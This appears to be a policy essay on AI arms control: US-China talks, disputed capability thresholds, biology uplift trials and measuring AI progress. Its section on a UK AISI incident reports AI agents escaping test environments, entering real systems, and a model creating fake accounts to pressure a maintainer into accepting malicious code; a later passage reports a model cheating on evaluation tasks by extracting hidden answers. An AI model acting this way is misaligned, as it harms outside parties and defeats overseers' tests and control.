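# Disputed Facts in AI Arms Control: How Disagreement About Dangerous Capabilities and the Pace of Progress Affects Verification and Trust

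## Verification, threat models and the state of AI arms control

In arms control, rival states agree to limit their weapons or how they use them. Because these states do not trust one another, most serious agreements include some way to check compliance. Checking depends on the parties agreeing about certain facts, such as what makes a weapon dangerous or what a measurement shows. Governments have argued over such facts in nuclear and chemical arms control for decades. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes the problem harder because it changes from month to month and most of its uses are civilian.

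For example, the US and Chinese accounts of a November 2026 meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping differ on military AI. The two presidents met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side would launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Beijing's account, issued by the state news agency Xinhua and reproduced in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains no agreement on military AI. In it, Xi urges both countries to coordinate against AI security risks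 and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control".

Washington reports a joint commitment about military operations, while Beijing reports a general principle that Xi voiced about all AI. The two versions do not directly contradict each other, since governments choose what to put in such summaries and can leave out a commitment without denying it. But a third country, or the next American administration, could not tell from them whether China has promised anything. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the commitment would operate.

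### Basic terms

A threat model describes who could cause a harm, how, and how severe it would be. In one AI threat model, a person without laboratory training makes a pathogen with a chatbot's help and starts an outbreak. In another, a military delegates targeting to software, the software misreads a radar signal, and a border incident becomes a war before any officer has reviewed what happened.

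Each of these depends on threat-model facts, the empirical claims that must be true for the threat to be real. For the pathogen, the main one is whether the chatbot gives uplift, meaning that it makes the person better able to do the harmful task than other available tools, such as a textbook or a search engine, would. For the radar case, it matters how often the software errs and whether an officer would have caught the error in time. Two governments can accept the same threat model and still disagree about its facts.

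Monitoring means collecting evidence about a party's activities, for example with satellites or inspectors. Verification means using that evidence to judge whether the party is keeping an agreement. Monitoring is largely technical, but verification ends in a political decision because no monitoring system catches everything. A government calls verification adequate when it accepts the remaining risk of undetected cheating.

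Treaties often limit a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what governments fear. The 1972 SALT I agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers because satellites could count silos but not missiles in storage. For AI, the usual candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A treaty would set a compute threshold at which an obligation begins.

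Suppose a treaty required its parties to declare every training run above 10^26 operations. A monitor who knew that a data center held 100,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations per second, could calculate that the site performs 10^20 operations per second and would reach that threshold in 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days. Nobody would dispute that arithmetic, but the parties would also have to agree, or at least act as if they agreed, on the threat-model fact of whether a model trained with 10^26 operations is dangerous and one trained with a tenth as many is safe.

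### Three kinds of dispute

Disagreements about such facts have different causes, and the two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting could be an instance of any of them.

Sometimes one side knows something that the other does not. Only the people in the room know what Trump and Xi told each other about military AI. A more serious case is the memo that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote in the spring of 2026. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that it accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. If American intelligence agencies have the proof, outsiders cannot assess it unless it is disclosed. If the campaigns took place, the people who ran them know more about their extent than Washington does. Disputes over hidden information end when someone discloses it, and this is why much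 of verification consists of finding ways to disclose one thing without revealing others.

In a dispute of interpretation, both sides see the same evidence but read it differently, because they started with different beliefs or disagree about how much the evidence proves. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced AI chip that China may buy under license. His explanation was that China is trying to build its own chips and is "probably many years behind". Another analyst could take the small number of orders as a sign that Chinese chips already work well enough.

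Probability theory keeps those two sources of difference apart:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability if it is false)

Suppose two analysts are assessing whether a model gives dangerous uplift, and both accept that a certain test result is three times as likely if it does than if it doesn't. One starts with odds of 1 to 9 and ends at 1 to 3, a probability of 25 percent. The other starts at even odds and ends at 75 percent. Neither has made a mistake, but a government that acts whenever dangerous uplift is more likely than not would act on the second analyst's estimate and not on the first's. Three more independent results of the same strength would bring them to 90 and about 99 percent, which would largely resolve the disagreement. But if the first analyst thought the test worthless, that analyst's estimate would stay at 10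 percent however many results came in. It therefore helps if the parties agree on what a test would show before anyone runs it.

A side may also claim something because it is convenient. Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using in cyberattacks. That may well be true, but it also supports a policy the administration already wanted, so outsiders have reason to ask for the evidence. They have the same reason to question the Shenzhen accounts. Bessent presented the military commitment as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, and Beijing may have had its own reasons for not publishing a limit on its armed forces. When a side makes a claim only because it is convenient, more evidence does little to change its position. The prospect of public exposure by someone other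 governments believe can change its behavior.

It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a disputed claim rests on secret evidence, an honest difference of interpretation or convenience, and most real disputes involve a mixture. A government with real but secret proof and a government with none will both ask others to take their word. Negotiators who send scientists to settle a convenient assertion will face one technical objection after another, while those who treat an honest difference of interpretation as bad faith may end the talks.

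### What exists in late 2026

No binding treaty limits AI as a weapon. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, is binding but does not cover national defense. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese presidents agreed on a dialogue and promised a channel for reporting incidents.

The dialogue grew out of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent, a finance official, led the American side's work on the incident channel.

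The two governments released their summit texts within a day of each other. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) summarizes the Chinese text. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the AI passages together. They match almost clause for clause, so the delegations probably worked from a common draft. Both announce a dialogue to exchange views on "risks and benefits", with another exchange due by or in November, and both promise a bilateral communication channel for incidents.

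The United States and China use different names for their AI talks. The White House calls them the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue and announced that both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, in place of "artificial intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Beijing calls them the AI Dialogue. Three days after the summit, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun still referred to "inter-governmental dialogue on AI" (Xinhua, 2026, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*). Anyone can compare the texts and see that Beijing did not adopt the new term. Trump applies it to AI in general, so the practical difference is probably small for now. But researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems that far exceed human ability in nearly every field,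 and a party to a binding treaty could use that narrower meaning to argue that most of its models fall outside the rules.

A larger gap concerns the word "incident", which the White House fact sheet does not define. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that before the summit the American side had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats. Berkowitz found it equally unclear what each side would tell the other. If criminals used a Chinese model to break into the computers of several American hospitals, Washington might see a national security incident, while Beijing might see an ordinary crime in which the model was one tool among many, and send no alert. American officials could then mistake the silence for concealment, although Chinese officials had only applied a different threat model.

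Expectations for November were more ambitious. In a speech in New York on 10 November, covered in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. In October, 千龙网's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary that the Beijing news site Qianlong took from the state outlet China Economic Net, had similarly proposed that the two countries share experience and assess risks jointly to reduce misjudgment. Common testing methods would help with disputes over how to interpret results, since each side would at least know how the other had arrived at them.

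The Shenzhen meeting added less. Neither Bessent's remarks to CNBC, as AsiaOne reported them, nor Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions a session of the dialogue. The main addition was the military commitment in Bessent's version, which goes further than the November 2024 statement in which Xi and Joe Biden affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers.

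According to Xinhua, the two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", a phrase that dates from the Beijing summit in May. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* compared the two governments' accounts of that summit and concluded that they meant different things by the phrase. Washington presented a set of practical deals, while Beijing presented a doctrine for the whole relationship. Liu called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". Vague wording lets both sides sign, but it makes it harder to decide later whether a particular act broke the agreement.

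At present nobody has to decide that, because the published terms of the dialogue set no limits and require no declarations or inspections. A government that neglected its promise to exchange views would hardly be cheating, and there is nothing else in the terms to verify.

### Whether to negotiate limits at all

People who want binding constraints point to the race between the two countries. Each fears that the other will not slow down if it does, so both move faster than they would if they trusted each other. Supporters argue that a mutual limit with credible checks would let them slow down together, and researchers have published several designs for such agreements. ChinaTechNews noted that the September summit followed weeks of calls for stricter regulation from prominent people in technology and politics.

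China's official position is similar to this one but not identical. Guo said that China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two presidents had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). But supporting global governance in principle commits China to little, and Guo named no limit that China would accept.

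The Trump administration wants talks without commitments. Kratsios wrote after the September summit that the United States was committed to dialogue but that the talks must not "drift toward global governance". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump had said at the time of the summit that new guardrails might endanger American leadership, and that he opposed global rules again at APEC while Xi urged coordination on safety. A reasonable defense of this position is that a country that only talks loses little if the other side is dishonest, and that a working phone line may stop an accident from becoming a crisis. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the September results as an effort to make stability "more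 durable and institutionalized". Others would build trust in other areas first. The consultant George Chen told Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that early results there could help. The weakness of the administration's position is that talks alone leave both countries as free to race as before.

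A different objection is that arms control does not suit AI at all. A missile silo has one purpose and stays where it is, whereas an AI model is a file that its owner can copy, and a model that finds software flaws for defenders will find them for attackers too. Inspectors would need access to some of private companies' most valuable secrets to learn what a model can do. Negotiations also take years, while developers replace their models within months.

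Supporters of limits reply that the most capable models still need large data centers full of specialized chips, which inspectors can count. They add that governments can restrict uses instead of models, as in the commitment that Bessent described. But restrictions on use are hard to verify, because satellites cannot show whether an officer really reviewed a target before approving it.

Much of this argument depends on which models are dangerous. Counting data centers can help inspectors if only the largest training runs produce dangerous models, but it will miss dangerous small models that need only a few rented machines. The pace of progress also matters. An American official who thinks China is many years behind has little reason to accept a limit that would mostly bind American companies, but might think differently if the gap were a few months. A government that has already decided for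 or against negotiating therefore has a motive to prefer the facts that justify its decision, and its rivals know this when they hear its estimates.

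## Disagreement over what counts as a dangerous AI capability

No treaty defines a dangerous AI model, so the working definitions come mostly from the companies that build the models. Several publish capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before the company has to take stronger precautions. To decide whether a model has reached a threshold, an evaluator starts from a threat model, puts the threshold into words, chooses tests, tries to draw out the model's best performance and judges the results. Competent people can disagree at any of these steps. A dispute over whether a model is dangerous may actually be a disagreement about which attacker to worry about, or how much effort went into the testing.

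### From threat model to verdict

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report released with the model in September 2026. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom even a well-resourced team now needs to develop new weapons of this kind.

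These thresholds assume different attackers, and an evaluator has to decide which attacker matters more. An evaluator who fears lone amateurs will want to test how much a chatbot helps beginners, while one who fears a state program will want to observe experts using it. Real cases are scarce, but at least one involved trained users. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its model in ways that could support biological weapons development.

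The wording of a threshold can determine whether an AI system crosses it, even when everyone accepts the threat model. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record kept by a service that tracks companies' policies, the CB-2 threshold once described help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic replaced this with the present language about substituting for world-leading specialists, and called the change a clarification. The older threshold was easier to reach, because a model can help a team without being able to replace its best scientist. In June 2026 Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but still placed it below CB-2, though it called the judgement much less clear than for earlier models. An evaluator using the older wording could have accepted the same test results and concluded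 that Mythos 5 had reached CB-2.

Someone also has to choose the tests and interpret the results. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked experts to develop attack scenarios with the model and score its help from 0 to 4. Two of the three chemistry experts rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist. The third gave it 0, meaning it provided nothing beyond what a textbook or simple web search would. In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates worked with specialists in language models to plan a defense against an imaginary crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, which suggests that the model had made up for much of the missing expertise. Anthropic agreed that it largely had, but noted that the specialists still caught technical details the model missed. How much those details matter depends on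 what a real attacker would need, and a crop defense plan is only indirect evidence of that.

Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because the tester gave it too little time, the wrong tools or a poor prompt. It may also refuse, so Anthropic ran some of its tests on a version without the usual training to decline harmful requests. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment on the forum LessWrong, questions the effort behind one automated test, in which the model had to design RNA sequences. Anthropic allowed the model one million tokens (units of text) and two hours of tool use, and told human participants to spend at most two to three hours. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources, and wanted to see how the score would change with a larger budget.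 A low score on a small budget shows only that the model can do at least that well. A developer that wanted its model to fall below a threshold could therefore end elicitation early, without falsifying any results.

The last step is a judgement that tests alone cannot settle. The same reviewers agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably does not reach CB-2, but they objected that the decision depended heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic had disclosed no outside check of its biological and chemical assessment. Some outside testing exists in other areas, but it is limited. METR (2026), an American organization that evaluates advanced models, had ten business days of access to test Claude Opus 5.5 for its effect on AI research, and stated that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

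Putting a number in a threshold reduces the room for judgement but doesn't remove it. In September Anthropic concluded that its models had not reached the threshold for automated research, partly because it saw no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress that it could attribute to AI. It decided the same about the model it released in November, a decision Mowshowitz (2026) disputed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Since that range includes a doubling, anyone applying the threshold must decide whether to act on the best estimate or on the possibility of a higher one.

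### A laboratory trial and a precautionary decision

Biology offers the best chance to compare such judgements with an experiment. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomized trial to test whether large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) help beginners with laboratory work. Researchers call this an uplift trial.

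The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. The 76 people in the control group could use the internet, including YouTube, but no AI. The other 77 also had the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Before being assigned to groups, all participants took four hours of training in how to use such models. Both groups worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and the people who graded the results did not know who was in which group.

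The main measure was whether a participant completed three tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The virus was a type that researchers use to deliver genes and that is not known to cause disease. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759).

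The other results were more favorable to the AI. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the control group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group also got further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate than the control group on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model chosen after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models were least useful when exact details mattered. In the DNA task, they often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

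So the trial ruled out a very large benefit for these beginners but left a modest one likely. It also had less statistical power than planned. The researchers had expected 18.8 percent of the control group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to complete the main sequence, but the actual rates were far lower. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

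The probability rule from the previous section shows how much such a result should change someone's mind. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that the models double the odds of success and that they make no difference. The trial would find no significant effect about 64 percent of the time if the models double the odds, and about 95 percent of the time if they make no difference. The ratio is 0.64 ÷ 0.95, or roughly 0.67, so the analyst's probability that the models double the odds falls from 50 percent to about 40 percent. If the question were instead whether the models triple the odds, the probability would fall from 50 percent to about 22 percent. This calculation counts only whether the result was significant and ignores the data on individual steps, which pointed mildly toward a benefit.

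One of the models that participants could use was Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's 2025 *System card* for that model reported that the company could not rule out dangerous uplift and had released the model with stronger safeguards. By September 2026 Anthropic was treating its leading models as having reached CB-1. It called this conservative and admitted that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 passes that threshold. It decided that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would notice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reached the same two conclusions. Anthropic nevertheless applied to both models the expanded biological safeguards that it had introduced for earlier ones.

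The November decision concerned Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations must apply for Mythos. Anthropic again placed the model below CB-2, although the scores had risen. Graders estimated that the teams in its expert exercises would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, according to the passages of the system card that Mowshowitz quotes. But no report had scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision and asked what higher number would have changed it. Without an answer, outsiders cannot use the scores to predict when Anthropic will declare the threshold crossed.

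The trial and these decisions differ partly because they assessed different things. The trial tested models from the middle of 2025, more than a year older than those Anthropic was judging, and most participants had less training than the people CB-1 describes. It did not cover how an attacker would obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warned that their estimate might not be suitable as a worst case.

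Even with the same models and people, though, the null result and the precaution could be consistent. The trial tested for evidence of a benefit, whereas Anthropic considered whether it could rule one out. Someone choosing safeguards also has to weigh the harm from each possible mistake. Suppose safeguards do one unit of harm, mostly by blocking questions from legitimate researchers, and would prevent 1,000 units of harm if the model does give dangerous uplift. They are then worth having if the probability of dangerous uplift exceeds one in a thousand, so an analyst who puts it at 40 percent and one who puts it at 5 percent should both want them.

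Safeguards can burden ordinary users, and Anthropic has adjusted its own for that reason. Fable 5 hands sensitive biology questions to a less capable model, and in its early months it did the same with many ordinary questions about health and schoolwork. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update in August that cut these handoffs by about 85 percent in the company's tests. If the penalty for crossing a threshold were a halt to development, the burden would be hundreds of times greater, and a probability of danger that easily justified a filter might not justify a halt. Governments negotiating such a penalty would therefore dispute the evidence more than Anthropic has to.

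A rival government could also mistake a precaution for a finding. When Anthropic treats a model as having CB-1 capabilities, it means the company cannot show that the model lacks them. A foreign official could in good faith misread this as proof that American companies are selling a tool for making weapons, or as exaggeration because a randomized trial found no significant effect.

### Mythos and the limits of a cyber threshold

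In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but did not release it to the public because of its skill in cyberattack and defense. The company gave selected partners access for defensive use through a program called Project Glasswing. Its scaling policy did not require this restriction, so the company was relying on its own judgement rather than its written thresholds.

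The public release on 9 June came in two versions. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5, the general version, automatically sent higher-risk questions to weaker models. It says Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers with some safeguards lifted, in collaboration with the US government. Three days later, according to the archive page Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic suspended access to both after a US export-control directive. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that the order barred "foreign nationals" from using Fable 5 because foreign adversaries and others might get around its safeguards. Fable 5 was back in service by early August.

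Officials in Washington thus judged a model unsafe in foreign hands after its developer had judged it safe for general use. The officials and the developer may have agreed about what the model could do. Anthropic's decision depended on how well its safeguards would hold, whereas the government seems to have put more weight on who would benefit if they failed. That is hard to determine in cybersecurity, because the same skills help both attackers and defenders. Whether a release does net harm depends on how quickly defenders can patch their systems, which varies between countries and between hospitals.

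Also in June 2026, an American executive order set up a process for deciding which models deserve special treatment on these grounds. According to the Asia Society analysis, national security agencies will measure advanced cyber capabilities against a benchmark and determine when a system counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The benchmark is classified because publishing it could reveal what American agencies know about attack and defense. That is a sensible reason, but classification also means that a Chinese official could not check whether the threshold is reasonable or whether the agencies apply it evenly.

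Chinese commentators saw the April restriction as a political act. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting (2026), an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, described it as both a presentation of responsible stewardship and a claim to the moral high ground. Dong argued that access had followed geopolitical camps more closely than safety records. In the United States, the debate was largely about which agency should control such models and whether even a voluntary review would grow into a licensing system. American participants mostly assumed that Washington should decide who gets access, an assumption Dong did not share.

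### What the British incident showed about control

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, produced the year's most discussed evidence on loss of control, the threat model in which an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. On 4 August it reported that agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had taken 19 unauthorized actions during its cyber evaluations. Dong noted that the agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In October, AISI (2026) described the worst case more fully. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

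Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, its standard practice at the time, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models were off. In nine of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people or organizations.

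One evaluator could conclude that a model which goes this far to finish an exercise will do the same in an office, where it may have more access and less supervision. Another could answer that the conditions were unusual, and that a customer using the public version would have met several barriers that AISI had removed. The two would disagree about whether a safety claim should rest on the barriers or on the model's own behavior. AISI held that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves, but it also investigated why the model behaved as it did. Models may behave differently when tested, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this or better training explains why newer models did better.

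Even the size of the event depends on what one counts. The 19 actions involve models from two companies, the nine runs involve only Mythos 5, and AISI describes a single incident. Washington and Beijing would have to decide whether an event like this, which caused no damage, calls for one report, many or none through the channel they promised in September.

The companies treated such events as safety failures to investigate and disclose. On 21 July OpenAI had announced that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described three cases in which a Claude model had entered outside organizations' real systems. Anthropic urged other laboratories to do similar reviews. Even so, it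 did not raise its estimate of catastrophic risk from models acting against their developers' intentions, which it still called low in September. That threat model requires an AI system that people rely on heavily, that has extensive access to sensitive assets and that can hide its actions from oversight. Tricking a software maintainer is a worrying step in that direction, but it doesn't show that a model could deceive the people monitoring it.

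Dong read the August report as a sign that increasingly capable systems are hard to keep under control, and linked it to Xi Jinping's insistence on human control. The article concluded that outside parties should be able to repeat safety tests and check records of what a model did. American and Chinese readers could both accept the British findings more easily than Anthropic's account of its own model. AISI had reported problems with the models of two American companies, which made it harder to suspect the institute of favoring them.

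### Chinese and American risk categories

The official Chinese framework covers much more than the American one. China's national cybersecurity standards committee issued version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. It separates risks within the technology, such as unreliable models or poor data, from risks in its use and from wider effects on society, including lost jobs and emotional dependence on chatbots. The closest Chinese counterpart to Anthropic's policy is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI published in July 2025. The laboratory also released a report applying the framework to existing models.

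| Framework | Main risks | How it sets the line |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (China) | Flaws in the technology, harmful uses, wider social effects; includes nuclear, biological and chemical misuse and loss of control | Grades risk by the setting, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of use |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Cyberattack, biology and chemistry, persuasion, deception, self-replication, collusion between AI systems, uncontrolled AI research | A yellow line calls for stronger controls; a red line calls for a halt to development or deployment |
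| Anthropic's scaling policy | Known and novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Written descriptions of capability, which the company interprets |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Finding software flaws, developing attacks on them, harm to critical infrastructure | Classified benchmark; developers take part voluntarily |

The Chinese and American company-style frameworks resemble each other more than either resembles its own government's document. In 2025, the Shanghai researchers reported that no model they tested had crossed a red line, but they could not rule out most models being in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry. Anthropic had used nearly the same reasoning about Claude Opus 4 two months earlier. The frameworks differ mainly on persuasion, where the Shanghai researchers placed most models in the yellow zone. Anthropic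 tests how well its models could run influence campaigns but has no catastrophic threshold for that ability.

Both governments name the misuse of AI for biological and chemical weapons as a danger, which is encouraging for negotiators. The Asia Society analysis suggests that these weapons may be the easiest early subject for technical exchange, because neither country wants such capabilities to spread to third parties. Cyber capability is the central concern of the American order, but it is also a sensitive subject because the United States has accused China of intrusions into infrastructure. Even if both governments list the same risk, they could classify the same models differently. This could happen if Beijing graded a model mainly by how many people use it and in what setting, while Washington graded it by what it can do for one skilled attacker. The analysis also found that Beijing lacks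 a clearly empowered body to evaluate advanced models, so American experts may have no counterpart with the authority to commit to a definition.

### Do thresholds protect American industry?

Dong accepts that advanced models pose real cyber, biological and chemical risks, but argues that American terms such as "responsible scaling" and "frontier threshold" also serve industrial policy. The terms protect chosen companies, determine who may enter a market and make export controls look respectable. American institutions write most of the standards for American products, and outsiders can learn little about who certified a model. Dong argues that when the same words describe a danger and justify excluding a competitor, it is hard to separate the two purposes.

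Some of the evidence supports this. The June order divided users by nationality, regardless of what any of them had done. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing could use a model that their foreign competitors could not, whatever the reason for choosing those partners. The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 shared the Chinese complaint about certification, objecting that nobody independent had checked the biological assessment.

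The reply is that the thresholds have so far most visibly hurt American companies. Anthropic held back its best product for two months and later sold a version that declined to answer some of its customers' questions. The export order then forced it to suspend that product within days of launch. The order was a strange choice if Washington meant it to protect American industry because, according to the Asia Society analysis, it may have pushed other countries to consider Chinese models that no American order can switch off. The Shanghai framework further weakens the charge of protectionism, since Chinese researchers with no interest in protecting Anthropic's market also decided that AI developers need lines they should not cross.

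This reply shows that thresholds serve safety, but not that safety is their only purpose. The better test would be whether the American government treats Chinese and American models with the same measured capability in the same way, including when doing so would help the Chinese company. Outsiders cannot run that test while the benchmark is secret. Joint testing could supply part of the missing evidence, although Dong expects continued disputes over where to draw red lines and where the test data comes from.

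## Disagreement over how fast AI is progressing

An AI treaty depends on the pace of progress as well as on where it sets capability thresholds. If the United States and China agreed on which abilities are dangerous and banned every training run large enough to produce them, developers would still learn to get the same abilities from smaller runs. The speed of that learning would determine whether the ban worked for one year or six.

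The rate of progress also determines how useful a warning is. If inspectors discover an undeclared training run and the other side needs six months to respond, the warning is less useful the further the cheater can get in that time. A government that expects the race to end soon and the winner to keep its advantage permanently may not want a treaty that gives its rival any warning.

### How researchers measure the pace

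Most measurements of AI progress start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centered AI, found that benchmarks meant to stay hard for years now saturate within months, meaning that the best models all score too close to the maximum to be distinguished.

To follow progress for longer, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that

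score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Many of the models had taken several of the same tests, which allowed the researchers to estimate all the unknowns together. They found that the capability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

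Epoch AI, the research organization where three of them work, uses a rescaled version of this method for its index. On that index, the leading reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models.

Another approach measures AI ability in human working time. METR pays specialists to do most of the tasks in its collection, runs AI agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve to each agent's success rate, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human hours, at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. This length indicates how hard the task is, and an agent usually finishes much faster than a person would. Most of the tasks come from software, machine learning and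 cybersecurity.

METR (2026) calculated that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days over the whole period, but about every 131 days since 2023. During the six months that a government might need to respond to cheating, the horizon would grow by a factor of 1.9 at the slower rate and 2.6 at the faster one.

These measurements have become less reliable as models have improved. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable because its test set has too few tasks that long. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Counting those attempts as failures, which is METR's usual rule, gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR (2026) considered none of the three figures robust, and relied on other benchmarks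 and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Two governments could therefore report horizons from the same test runs that differ by a factor of more than twenty, depending on how they scored the cheating, and no treaty yet specifies which scoring rule to use.

Researchers also track the inputs to AI models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, while better methods have cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of roughly two to six a year. Together, these are equivalent to a tenfold to thirtyfold increase in compute every year. But inputs measure developers' effort, and the same effort can bring large gains in one field and small ones in another.

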